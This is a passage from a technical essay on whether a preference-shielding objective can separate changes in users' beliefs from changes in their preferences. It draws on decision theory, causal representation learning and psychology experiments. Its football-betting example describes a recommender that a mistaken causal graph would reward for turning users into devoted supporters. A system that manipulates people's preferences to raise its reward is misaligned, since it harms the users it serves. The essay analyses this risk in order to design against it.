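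Some theorists don't regard this as an error. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an early view that state-independent utility is a convenient normalisation, like choosing the zero point of a temperature scale. The resulting probabilities may differ from what the person believes, but every normalisation predicts the same choices, so on this view there is little reason to identify the actual beliefs.

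In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) deliberately choose a normalisation that fixes a single set of probabilities, scaling the utilities so that the first extra dollar counts the same in every state. They do this to preserve the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a risk-averse investor will buy at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected return beats that of a safe one. The theorem has no definite meaning until the probabilities used to calculate the expected return are fixed. Karni and Schmeidler say that their probabilities need not represent what the investor believes. The probabilities can even change with the investor's wealth, which would not normally affect a belief about, for example, the weather.

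Baccelli objects to treating such probabilities as beliefs. If a person's choices satisfy Savage's postulates, a theorist can always scale the utilities to be equal across states, but that doesn't make the scaling legitimate. The person would make the same choices whether or not the utilities were really equal, so he calls the assumption that they are equal "a metaphysical commitment of sorts" rather than an empirical approximation. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) similarly argues that the probabilities given by Karni and Schmeidler's approach represent belief better than the standard ones do. The two can differ even when a person's preferences look the same in every state.

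The normalisation is harmless for some uses of the probabilities but not others. Tsakas adapts Aumann's case to a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her when he is well, she gives him only a 50% chance. An insurer can use either figure because both predict the same insurance purchases, but someone predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer needs to know which is right.

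The stakes can also be political. Democrats and Republicans in the United States typically report very different chances that a given candidate will win an election. In his 2021 paper, Tsakas notes that some of this gap may come from what each side stands to gain or lose from the result, even when researchers pay for accuracy. He adds that the distinction between differing stakes and differing beliefs matters to anyone deciding whether to regulate misinformation. The same distinction matters for a PSO.

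### An illustration with a football club

In a hypothetical example, a betting app sells a ticket that pays $1 if a certain football club wins its next match. A user thinks the club is equally likely to win or lose (the app ignores draws) and values a dollar the same either way, so they will pay up to 50 cents for the ticket. The app then shows them a short film about the club. Afterwards, they value a dollar three times as much if the club wins as if it loses, and will pay up to 75 cents.

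The film may have convinced the user that the club is likely to win. In that case their probability of a win rose from 0.5 to 0.75, and a dollar is still worth 1 unit of utility in either state. Or the film may have made the user a supporter, who would enjoy spending money after a victory and take little pleasure in it after a defeat. Their probability then stayed at 0.5, but a dollar became worth 1.5 units if the club wins and 0.5 if it loses. For a bet that pays *x*₁ dollars after a win and *x*₂ after a defeat, the two explanations give

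0.75 × 1 × *x*₁ + 0.25 × 1 × *x*₂ and 0.5 × 1.5 × *x*₁ + 0.5 × 0.5 × *x*₂

Both come to 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂, so the two users rank every possible bet identically.

Each explanation corresponds to a causal graph:

film → belief → price paid ← preference

film → preference → price paid ← belief

Suppose the app's reward is the price the user pays, and its designer treats preferences as delicate state but allows the system to inform people. Under the first graph, the PSO counts the change in belief, so the film adds the full 25 cents to the reward. Under the second, the PSO holds the user's preferences as they were before the film. Someone with those preferences and a belief of 0.5 would still pay only 50 cents, so the film adds nothing to the reward.

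These two explanations are only the tidiest ones. The film could have changed both variables, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 will fit the same bets if the utilities change to match:

| Belief that the club will win, after the film | Worth of a dollar if it wins | Worth of a dollar if it loses | Credit under the PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | +25 cents |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.625 | +10 cents |
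| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.33 | −25 cents |

In the last row, the film made the user more pessimistic about the match but so devoted to the club that they pay more for the ticket anyway. This is psychologically far-fetched, but it fits the bets as well as the other rows do, so the bets don't determine even the sign of the permitted effect.

A designer who draws the first graph when the second is true will reward the system for turning people into supporters. The opposite mistake will give the system no credit for useful information. The app's records would look normal in both cases. The designer could avoid the choice by holding both belief and preference at their defaults, but then the system would get no credit for informing anyone.

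### Randomising the film

If the app shows the film to half of its users at random, it can rule out the possibility that existing supporters sought the film out. If the users who see it pay 75 cents on average and the others pay 50, the film caused the rise. Both graphs predict this result, because both contain a path from the film to the price, and the experiment measures only the film's total effect on the price.

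More detailed experiments on the film don't help either. In the coin example, rewinding the world and observing the same person under both actions would have supplied the missing fact. Here, the designer would learn only that this user pays 50 cents without the film and 75 with it, which is compatible with both graphs. Even if the designer recorded every bet the user would accept in each case, they still couldn't tell which graph is right.

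Paying the user for an accurate forecast would not show whether values or beliefs changed, because choosing a forecast is just choosing among bets. The most popular scheme is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error. Tsakas works out what a person with state-dependent utility would report. In the football example, the reported odds would equal the user's actual odds multiplied by the relative worth of a dollar in the two states. A new supporter who still thinks the match is even would report odds of 1 × (1.5/0.5) = 3, or a probability of 0.75. A user whom the film had convinced would also report 0.75. An unpaid answer would be a different kind of evidence, but the user might be dishonest or lack self-knowledge.

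Watching how the user responds to later news will not help either. Karni and Schmeidler observe that if two sets of probabilities fit a person's choices equally well, and each is updated by Bayes' rule, the new probabilities differ but the predicted choices still match. Suppose the user learns that the club's best striker is injured, and thinks this is three times as likely if the club will lose as if it will win. A convinced user's probability of a win drops from 0.75 to 0.5, so they will pay 50 cents for a dollar if the club wins. A new supporter's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but they still value a dollar after a win three times as much as one after a defeat, so they will also pay 50 cents.

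The graphs differ in what would happen if someone could set the user's belief directly. With belief fixed at 0.5, the film would have no effect on the price under the first graph and its full effect under the second. But the app controls only the film, so it cannot set the belief directly.

Some changes in values do not affect which bets a person chooses. Suppose the film makes the user want the club to win for its own sake, without changing what money is worth to them whether or not it wins. This adds a constant to the utility of every outcome in which the club wins. The expected utility of every bet rises by the same amount, that constant times the probability of a win, so the ranking of bets does not change. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds a similar gap in a model where utility depends on what would have happened under other decisions. In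 one version of that model, even a complete set of preferences determines utility only up to a separate constant for each type of individual. A betting app has no incentive to create this kind of devotion, since it brings in no extra money, but the film may still create it.

### Where the ambiguity stops

Choices still reveal something about values, because they show how a person ranks outcomes within a single state. If the film leads the user to choose a club scarf over an umbrella, and they would make the same choice whether the club wins or loses, a change in their belief about the match can't explain the choice.

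But the user may have come to believe that the scarf is well made. The example treated the scarf as a known outcome, which is true only relative to a fixed set of states, here a win and a defeat. Once the designer adds states for a good scarf and a bad one, choosing the scarf becomes another bet, and the choice no longer shows whether values or beliefs changed. Clicks have the same problem, because a user usually can't tell whether a post is good before opening it. A user who starts clicking on panda posts may now think they have a 60% chance of being good instead of 20%, or may enjoy a good one three times as much. The expected enjoyment triples either way. Whether there is a natural point to stop adding states depends partly on how we describe a person.

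The football example also assumed that the user maximises expected utility without mistakes. If people may reason badly, the ambiguity is wider, because different combinations of goals and biases can produce the same behaviour.

A designer can tell changed beliefs from changed values by assuming that some things don't change. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person's bets before and after a signal using one utility function, which is also the same in every state. Any change in the bets must then come from a change in beliefs. The model also recovers how informative the person takes the signal to be. Applied to the football user, it implies that their belief in a win rose from 0.5 to 0.75, as if they considered the film three times as likely to appear before a win as before a defeat.

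Stable utility is a reasonable starting point for an economist studying how people respond to news, but it rules out in advance the preference changes that a designer worried about manipulation is looking for. If the film cannot change the user's preferences, every change in the user's bets is a change of belief, the first graph is correct by assumption, and the PSO has nothing to block.

An assumption about how people update their beliefs is less circular. Suppose the film contains nothing relevant to the result except a pundit's forecast of a win, and that this pundit's forecasts are right 60% of the time, whichever way the match goes. A user who knows this and follows Bayes' rule raises their probability of a win from 0.5 to 0.6. The other 15 cents of the rise in price must then come from a change in what money is worth to them. The PSO credits the film with 10 cents, as in the second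 row of the table.

This works only if the designer knows how much the user trusts the pundit. A user who thinks the forecasts are right 75% of the time would go from 0.5 to 0.75 with no change in values. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* shows that someone who seems to overreact to a signal, given its actual accuracy, may be updating correctly given how accurate they believe it is. The designer would therefore have to measure the user's trust in the pundit separately, perhaps through bets on matches in which the user has no stake, and assume that the user really has none.

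## Can methods that learn hidden causes find a preference variable?

A betting app records only what its users will pay, while a video platform also records how long they watch, what they search for and what they share, across many countries and versions of its feed. Researchers in *causal representation learning*, a field of machine learning, try to infer a causal graph of hidden variables from data. They work mostly with images, where thousands of pixels depend on a few underlying facts, such as an object's position and lighting. If the same methods worked on a platform's records of its users, a designer could learn the preference node from data instead of drawing it by hand.

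### Hidden variables and mixed signals

In the standard set-up, a causal graph links hidden variables *z*, which produce recorded signals *x* = *g*(*z*). The function *g* is called the *mixing function* because each signal may depend on several hidden variables. The learner is given only *x* and must find the inverse of *g*, which would convert the signals back into the hidden variables, and the causal arrows between those variables.

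Records from a single, unchanging situation are not enough to identify the hidden variables. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that if the mixing can be nonlinear, different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, even when no hidden variable affects any other. Many methods therefore use several *environments*, in which the hidden variables behave differently but the mixing function stays the same. For a platform, the environments might be countries or versions of the feed. The designer would have to assume that a given combination of beliefs and preferences produces the same signals in all of them.

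No method can recover the names or units of the hidden variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the best realistic outcome as one in which each learned variable corresponds to one true variable, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. A weaker result recovers only blocks of variables. Recovering belief and preference as one block would not be enough for a PSO that holds preferences at their default while letting beliefs change.

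The best outcome is achievable if each environment comes from a hard intervention on a single hidden variable. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2023 that two suitably paired hard interventions per variable are enough, even if the causal effects and the mixing are nonlinear. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023), Jin and Syrgkanis consider such data unrealistic. Someone who doesn't yet know what the hidden variables are can't easily target one, and may be unable to cut it off from its causes. Whether anyone could intervene this way on a person's preferences is a separate question. Jin and Syrgkanis asked what a learner can recover without hard interventions.

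### The graph without all of its variables

Their main theorem concerns linear models, in which each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus some random noise, and each signal is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. It makes four main assumptions:

- The graph and the mixing are the same in every environment.
- There are at least as many environments as hidden variables.
- The noise terms are independent, no two have the same distribution, and at most one follows a bell curve.
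- The strengths of the arrows into each variable vary enough between environments that no fixed linear equation relates them.

The environments can otherwise differ in any way, and several variables may change at once.

Under these assumptions, the data determine the whole causal graph up to relabelling, even though the learner never observes any of the graph's variables. A designer would learn how many arrows there are and which way they point, which addresses one of the questions that a log of clicks didn't settle.

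However, the data do not determine all of the variables. Jin and Syrgkanis, following earlier work by Burak Varıcı and colleagues, say that one variable *surrounds* another if it is a parent of that variable and of all that variable's children. A learner can recover the surrounded variable only mixed with the one that surrounds it, in unknown proportions. This *surrounded-node ambiguity* arises because any effect the surrounded variable has on its children could partly be an effect of the parent that surrounds it.

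A better algorithm would not help. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that for every model satisfying their assumptions, another model also satisfies them and generates the same data in every environment, but mixes each surrounded variable with all the variables that surround it. This holds even if each environment changes only one hidden variable, as long as the interventions are soft.

They also prove a similar result for models that need not be linear. The learner needs several sufficiently different soft interventions on each hidden variable separately, but doesn't need to know which variable each one targets. As in the linear case, the learner recovers the graph but can recover surrounded variables only as mixtures, and no method can do better from such data.

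Jin and Syrgkanis tested an algorithm for the linear case on randomly generated models with five, eight or ten hidden variables. It recovered about 80% of the models. Estimates of variables that nothing surrounds were usually close to the truth. Estimates of surrounded variables were typically close to some mixture of the right variables but far from the true variable, as the theorem predicts.

### Belief, preference and choice

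The ambiguity applies to a preference node. Let *B* be how endangered a user believes pandas are, *P* how much the user cares about pandas, and *C* how much panda content they choose to watch. Learning that pandas are endangered may make someone care about them more, so *B* affects *P*. It may also make news about pandas seem more important even if the person doesn't care about them any more than before, so *B* affects *C* directly. Since *P* also affects *C*, *B* is a parent of both *P* and *P*'s only child, *C*, so it surrounds *P*.

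Jin and Syrgkanis illustrate their algorithm with a graph of this shape, but they don't give its variables psychological labels. They note that the ambiguity affects the second and third variables, which here are *P* and *C*. A platform can identify *C* by measuring viewing directly, but this does not help identify *P*.

For a simple numerical version, suppose that

*P* = *B* + noise and *C* = *P* + *B* + noise

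where the two noise terms are independent. Raising *B* by one unit raises *C* by 2 in total, 1 directly and 1 through *P*. Now define a new variable *P*′ = *P* + 0.5*B*. Substituting it into the equations gives

*P*′ = 1.5*B* + noise and *C* = *P*′ + 0.5*B* + noise

with the same noise terms as before. The graph has the same three arrows. Every recorded signal also has an equivalent description in the new terms. For example, a signal equal to *P* + 2*B* is also equal to *P*′ + 1.5*B*. The two models therefore fit the platform's records equally well.

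They disagree about how belief affects choice. The total effect of *B* on *C* is still 2, but the part that bypasses the "preference" variable has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Other mixtures give other answers:

| Variable treated as the preference | Effect of *B* on *C* that bypasses it | Effect of *B* on *C* through it |
|---|---|---|
| *P* − 0.5*B* | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| *P* | 1 | 1 |
| *P* + 0.5*B* | 0.5 | 1.5 |
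| *P* + 2*B* | −1 | 3 |

The effect that bypasses the preference can be any number except 0 and 2, because either value would remove an arrow and the data establish that all three arrows exist.

A PSO that permits changes in belief but not in preference would reward the system for this effect. Suppose a documentary raises *B* by one unit, and a striking thumbnail raises *C* by 0.7 without affecting belief or preference. If *P* is the preference node, the documentary earns 1 and the system chooses it over the thumbnail. If *P*′ is the preference node, the documentary earns 0.5 and the system chooses the thumbnail. Although *B* is a recanting witness in this graph, the effect is identifiable in a linear model with known variables, so the disagreement comes entirely from not knowing which variable is the preference.

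More environments do not help. Suppose that in some country *P* = *aB* + noise and *C* = *cP* + *bB* + noise. Then *P*′ = (*a* + 0.5)*B* + noise, and *C* = *cP*′ + (*b* − 0.5*c*)*B* + noise. *P*′ is defined the same way in every country, and only the strengths of the arrows differ. An additional country rules out a mixture only if one of those strengths happens to be exactly zero.

The equations also show why hard interventions are more powerful than soft ones, even though a soft intervention can come as close to a hard one as we like. Suppose an intervention reduces the effect of *B* on *P* from 1 to 0.001, and so reduces its effect on *P*′ from 1.5 to 0.501. Both descriptions are of a soft intervention on one variable, so neither is preferable. If the intervention instead removes the effect on *P* entirely, *B* still has an effect of 0.5 on *P*′. A designer who knows that the intervention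 cut the preference off from its causes can then rule out *P*′. But the designer has to know this about the intervention before looking at the records.

### When the ambiguity disappears

If beliefs about pandas do not affect how much people care about them, *B* is not a parent of *P*, so it does not surround *P* and the learner can recover *P* up to scale. If *P* instead affects *B*, as in wishful thinking, the learner can still recover *P* up to scale, but *P* surrounds *B*, so the learner recovers belief mixed with preference. This mixing does no harm in the linear example, because the PSO holds *P* at its default and a unit change in belief has the same effect on *C* whichever mixture the designer uses.

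The ambiguity also disappears if preference directly affects some behaviour that belief does not directly affect. Suppose that caring about pandas makes people choose one as their profile picture, and that believing pandas are endangered affects this choice only by making people care. Let *D* = *dP* + noise represent this behaviour, where *d* varies between environments. In terms of *P*′, this becomes *D* = *dP*′ − 0.5*dB* + noise. Using *P*′ therefore requires an extra arrow from *B* to *D* whose strength is exactly −0.5 times that of the arrow from *P*′ in every environment. The theorem's assumptions exclude such coincidences, so only *P* remains.

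A designer could check whether such a behaviour exists, because the data determine the graph, including whether some variable has an arrow from *P* but none from *B*. The difficulty is more likely to be finding such a behaviour, since clicks and bets depend on beliefs as well as preferences.

Recent theorems have relaxed some of the other assumptions without removing the ambiguity. Ng and colleagues recover the full graph for a class of nonlinear causal models with almost any smooth, one-to-one mixing function. The interventions can be soft, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. But surrounded variables remain mixed with the variables that surround them. The published version includes a claim to improve on Jin and Syrgkanis on this point, but the updated version omits it. By Ng and colleagues' formula, the graph of *B*, *P* and *C* would require at least 18 environments,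 whereas the linear theorem requires three. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) returns to the linear case and finds the same ambiguity.

Some results do recover every hidden variable. Ng and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists one that uses soft interventions but requires hidden variables with limited ranges and a polynomial mixing function. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the graph and all the hidden variables are identifiable up to scale and relabelling. The number of environments required grows only logarithmically with the number of hidden variables. These theorems are consistent with Jin and Syrgkanis, because the models with *P* and *P*′ generate identical records, and any theorem that selects one must assume something that excludes the other. A designer needs to know whether that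 assumption is true of users.

### Which variable is the preference?

Even if a method recovered the graph perfectly, the designer would only have variables labelled 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the graph has arrows from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, and the designer knows that 3 is viewing. Variable 1 could be a belief that shapes a preference, or a preference that shapes a belief. In the numerical example, an action that raises variable 1 by one unit raises viewing by 2. The PSO gives this action a credit of 1 if variable 1 is a belief, but no credit if it is a preference, because the PSO then holds it at its default. The theorems apply equally to both cases because their assumptions don't involve beliefs or preferences.

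Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a system need not have a unique causal representation. If they are right, a designer can't count on the right variables standing out as the true causes. They define a set of variables as a causal representation if some causal model of those variables correctly predicts what interventions do, given a chosen set of interventions and a rule for deciding which real-world actions count as which intervention. Several sets of variables can meet this standard for the same system, including useless ones such as a single variable that is always zero. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that researchers need further criteria for choosing a representation. One criterion could be that a variable represents what a person values for its own sake, but the designer would have to supply that criterion.

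They also argue that identifiability does not guarantee correct predictions about new actions. Even if the data from the observed environments provably determine a model, an action outside those environments might change several of the model's variables at once. To rely on the model, we need assumptions about all the actions we might take, not only those already tried. This is a serious problem for a recommender, since training may lead it to show combinations of posts that no earlier version of the feed contained.

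One of their examples, with deliberately simplified numbers, shows how a reasonable-looking variable can fail. Heart disease rises by 2 for each unit of "bad" cholesterol (LDL) and falls by 1 for each unit of "good" cholesterol (HDL). A model that uses only total cholesterol can fit the observed data perfectly, and it predicts that raising the total by one unit will raise heart disease by 0.5. But raising the total has no single effect, because heart disease rises by 2 if the added unit is LDL and falls by 1 if it is HDL.

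A learned variable for "interest in pandas" could have the same defect if it were the sum of a fondness for pandas and a habit of clicking on them. Two posts might raise the sum equally but have different effects on what the user watches next month, because one makes the user fonder of pandas and the other strengthens the habit. Holding the sum at its default would also treat the two posts alike, even if the designer objects to only one of these changes.

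### What clicks leave out

All of Jin and Syrgkanis's results assume that the mixing function from hidden variables to signals is *injective*, meaning that two users who differ in any hidden variable must produce different records. This is plausible for a sharp photograph of a few objects, where moving an object changes the pixels. It is much less plausible for clicks. Because a click is only a yes or a no, many users with slightly different preferences will leave the same record.

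With a longer record of thousands of clicks, a platform could estimate the probability that a user clicks on a panda post, provided the user's preferences stayed the same throughout. But if every recorded signal depends only on the user's expected enjoyment, the platform still can't separate the user's beliefs about the post from their preferences.

The football example is an extreme case, because even a complete record of bets is not an injective function of beliefs and values. The theorems of causal representation learning assume that the designer has some signal besides the bets that distinguishes a convinced user from a new supporter, so they do not solve the problem that decision theorists found.

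Methods designed for coarse data avoid part of this difficulty by assuming that the hidden variables are coarse too. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, study hidden variables that take only two values, with signals that can be yes-or-no answers, counts or continuous measurements. In one application, educational testing, the hidden variables are skills a student has or lacks, and the signals are answers to test questions. They prove that the data determine the hidden variables up to relabelling, except for a negligible set of parameter values. Their method needs only one environment and no interventions.

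Their result depends on sparse links between hidden variables and signals, along with other conditions. Some such restriction is necessary because yes-or-no variables can be mixed too. For example, we could replace "cares about pandas" with a variable that equals 1 when exactly one of "cares about pandas" and "believes they are endangered" is true. Together with the belief, this new variable carries the same information as the original pair. Each question on a test might draw on only a few skills, and teachers often know which ones. It is harder to say which clicks depend on a user's preferences but not on their beliefs.

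Zhang and colleagues' procedure also recovers arrows only as far as patterns of statistical independence determine them. In the graph of *B*, *P* and *C*, every pair of variables is connected by an arrow, so there are no independencies. All six orderings of the three variables would fit, including those in which watching panda videos comes first. The designer could rule out some orderings from general knowledge, but the procedure would not show which of belief and preference shapes the other.

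The problem is even harder if preferences can have more than two levels. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) explains that its proof would then need each signal to take at least as many values as the hidden variable has levels. If a user can dislike, tolerate or love pandas, each signal would need at least three values, but a click has only two. The paper describes identifiability as extremely hard to establish for yes-or-no data when hidden variables can have any number of levels.

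### Tests with known hidden causes

The theorems also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so they do not show how well the methods work in practice. This is hard to test on people because nobody knows the true values of the hidden variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical device in which those values are known.

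The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarising filters on rotating frames, and sensors measure the light at several points. An experimenter sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters. These inputs are the hidden causes that a method has to recover from the images and sensor readings. An ordinary model trained on the correct answers could read all five from new images, so the task is possible. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces similar images without the noise of a real camera and light source.

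They tested one method from each of three families. The first, a contrastive method, requires environments that each result from an intervention on a single input. They gave it 10,000 images from each of six such environments and chose the inputs according to the kind of causal model the method assumes. Its recovery score is the average correlation between each true input and the learned variable matched to it, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. The learned graph contained 2.0 errors on simulated images and an average of 7.6 on real ones. For comparison, five variables form only ten pairs. On the real images, five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs.

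Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the real images, since the method assumes that the hidden variables determine the image exactly. User data would probably be noisier, because the same person with the same beliefs and preferences may click one day and not the next.

The second method compares different *views* of the same situation, such as an image and a set of sensor readings, and looks for the causes they share. It recovered the three colours but not the angles of the filters, even though each angle had one view that was an almost perfect measurement of it. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images and information about which input the experimenter changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data. Its learned variables scored an average of 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data for predicting the inputs they were supposed to represent,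 where 1 is perfect. Since neither method did much better in simulation, real-world noise can't be the main explanation for their failures. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out poor optimisation or an unsuitable neural network.

This benchmark tests only part of what a designer would need. The experimenters chose the causal relationships between the inputs, so the results show whether the methods work on real mixing, but not whether their assumptions about causal structure hold in nature. Success in the tunnel would not have shown that the methods work on people, but failure is more informative because the tunnel is much simpler than most systems anyone would want to apply them to.

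A larger benchmark gave similar results. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used realistic computer-generated images and videos of physical processes, robots and traffic. On three image scenes, the best method had an average recovery score of 0.58, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on the correct values. On two video scenes, no method scored much above 0.25. Chen and colleagues deliberately used image data that violated some of the methods' assumptions. For example, the best method needed more than the four environments it had, and its score improved when it was given enough. Wrong environment labels lowered scores more than having too few environments did.

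The image results also show that a method can capture the hidden variables jointly without separating them. One contrastive method scored 0.97 when its learned variables were used together to predict the true ones, but only 0.43 when each learned variable had to match a single true one. A similar model of users might predict their behaviour very well without separating belief from preference.

In both benchmarks, the ordinary models succeeded because researchers could train them on the true values of the hidden variables. To train such a model on users, a designer would need people whose preferences are already known.

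## Can experiments change a person's preferences and nothing else?

The methods for finding hidden variables would work much better if someone could set a person's preference without changing anything else in their mind. In the panda example, an intervention known to cut preference off from belief would have ruled out every mixture of the two. Psychologists often try to manipulate one mental state at a time. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that these attempts rarely succeed, and that this is one reason psychology has so few good theories.

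### Changing a post and changing a mind

An experiment meets Eronen and Bringmann's standard for showing that *X* causes *Y* only if the intervention affects *Y* through *X* alone. A drug trial can meet this standard if researchers assign patients at random and the pill contains no other active ingredient. Many psychology experiments can meet it too, because they manipulate something outside the mind, such as a picture, a sound or a lesson. A platform can likewise measure a post's effect on clicks by showing the post to a random half of its users.

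The graph for a PSO also has arrows from belief to preference and from each of them to clicks. Testing those arrows requires changing the belief or the preference itself, but experimenters can change mental states only indirectly, through instructions and other stimuli. These stimuli usually change several states at once, which makes the intervention *fat-handed*. For example, nobody can currently make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety.

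Eronen and Bringmann illustrate the problem with *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people resist a plate of cookies and then work on a difficult puzzle. If they give up early, they may have used up their self-control, but they may also be annoyed or less motivated. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory, until a replication across many laboratories found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. Even a large effect would not have shown that a shortage of self-control made people give up.

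It is also hard to check what an intervention did, because psychologists measure mental states through self-reports or behaviour. Researchers often try to deplete people's self-control by having them cross out letters according to complicated rules, but in 2019 Wimmer and colleagues found no evidence that this task affected self-control. A platform would have the same difficulty with a film meant to change only what users believe about pandas. It could ask users afterwards how much they care about pandas, but their answers might reflect how endangered they now think pandas are.

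### Why softness is the smaller problem

Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that interventions on the mind are usually both soft and fat-handed, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Softness alone is less damaging. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of adding $5,000 to each participant's income. Education and other causes still affect what people earn, so the intervention is soft, but if the money goes to a random group and changes nothing except income, the experiment can still show the effects of income.

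Eberhardt even constructs a case in which a soft intervention can distinguish two models that no hard intervention can. The models share three observed variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two hidden ones. In both models *x* affects *y* and *y* affects *z*, but in one of them *x* also affects *z* directly. They predict the same observations, and the same results when an experimenter randomises any one or two of the observed variables. Yet a soft intervention that raises a single conditional probability of *y* from 0.8 to 0.85 tells them apart. If *x* were a belief, *y* a preference and *z* viewing, the models would differ in whether the belief affects viewing directly, which is the effect a PSO permits.

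This requires an exact numerical coincidence, which is unlikely, though a near-coincidence could also mislead someone with a limited sample. The example also shows why soft interventions are hard to use. The probability in question applies only to cases with a particular value of a hidden variable, so the experimenter would have to target something they can't observe. Changing only one of *y*'s other conditional probabilities instead can leave the two models indistinguishable. Unlike a hard intervention, a soft one generally requires knowing what normally causes its target. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) likewise concludes that the best intervention depends on the experiment and on what the researcher can assume.

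Demanding hard interventions on the mind also faces a philosophical objection. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses John Campbell's claim that the usual account of causation needs amending for psychology because it requires "surgical", or hard, interventions. If an intervention fixed someone's concern for pandas in this way, they would care exactly as much after learning that pandas were thriving. It is debatable whether such a fixed state would still work like an ordinary preference.

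### Is preference like total cholesterol?

Even a perfectly targeted intervention has an unclear result if its target is a mixture. Spirtes and Scheines worked through an earlier version of the cholesterol example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and a person with one high and one low has a "medium" total. For that person, the chance of heart disease is 80% if LDL is the high one and 10% if HDL is. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore raise the risk far above the population average, about 48% in their example, or lower it far below that.

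A randomised trial would produce one number, which would depend on how the drug in the trial happened to change the two components, and the researchers could not detect this dependence from the results. Spirtes and Scheines would rather report the whole range of possible effects, or answer "can't tell".

A PSO contains an instruction of the same form, because it sets the user's preference to its default value. Suppose a "fondness for pandas" score adds enjoyment of watching pandas to concern for their survival. Two users with the same score could respond in opposite ways to a post about a zoo buying a cub. A training model that contains only the score would predict the average response of users with that score, just as the prediction for people with medium total cholesterol is 61% because most of them have high LDL. The model's prediction is right only if the default policy would produce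 the same mix of enjoyment and concern as the data.

A mixture does not always make an effect ambiguous. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whichever component is responsible. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, although its effect on another disease that depends only on HDL remains ambiguous. Data can also distinguish the two versions. Knowing whether a person has the HDL-related disease improves a prediction of heart disease from the total in the first version, but not in the second, where only the total matters.

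A platform could run a similar check. If users with the same fondness score click differently depending on whether they donate to conservation charities, the score may be combining things that have different effects, though wealth or age could also explain the difference by affecting both donations and clicks. If donations and other signs of fondness don't improve predictions based on the score, the score may be good enough for predicting clicks, but it could still be measuring a belief.

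Many psychological labels would probably fail this kind of check. Eronen's *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (2024) gives the example of "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. These probably have different causes and effects, so a questionnaire that gives one score for all three does not measure a single cause of people's answers. Statistical methods that look for common factors behind the answers don't solve this problem, because different causal structures can explain the same correlations equally well.

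Eronen accepts that such scores can still be useful for prediction, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. A recommender can use any score that predicts clicks. But predictive value alone is little help to the designer of a PSO, which holds the score fixed to block an influence. This works only if the influence runs through what the score represents.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, separates three problems that call for different remedies. In two of them, the effect itself is unclear, so a better experiment would not help. One arises when a variable combines components with very different effects. Researchers should usually replace such a variable with its components, unless the differences are small enough to tolerate. The other arises when people disagree about what the variable means, as they do about race, so even an ideal intervention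 on it has no agreed meaning. Preference has some of this difficulty too, since one designer might count a habit of clicking as part of it and another might not.

Fat-handedness is different, because the effect may be well defined even when an experiment gives a biased estimate of it. In Dong's example, people who lose weight through exercise may live longer than people who lose the same amount by dieting, because exercise also improves health in other ways. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman take this as a reason to study diet and exercise instead of obesity. Dong replies that researchers could estimate the separate benefit of exercise and subtract it. To do this for a film about pandas, researchers would need to know how much of its effect on viewing bypassed the mental state under study, which is much of what the experiment was supposed to find out.

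### An experiment on attitudes to meat

*Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) analyses an experiment that tried to disturb people's attitudes one at a time. Participants rated 11 statements about meat on a seven-point scale, then read a short scenario aimed at one of the statements and rated all 11 again. The researchers repeated this for each statement. Some statements were about facts, such as whether meat production harms the environment. Others expressed a taste ("I like the taste of meat"), a moral judgement or a feeling of guilt.

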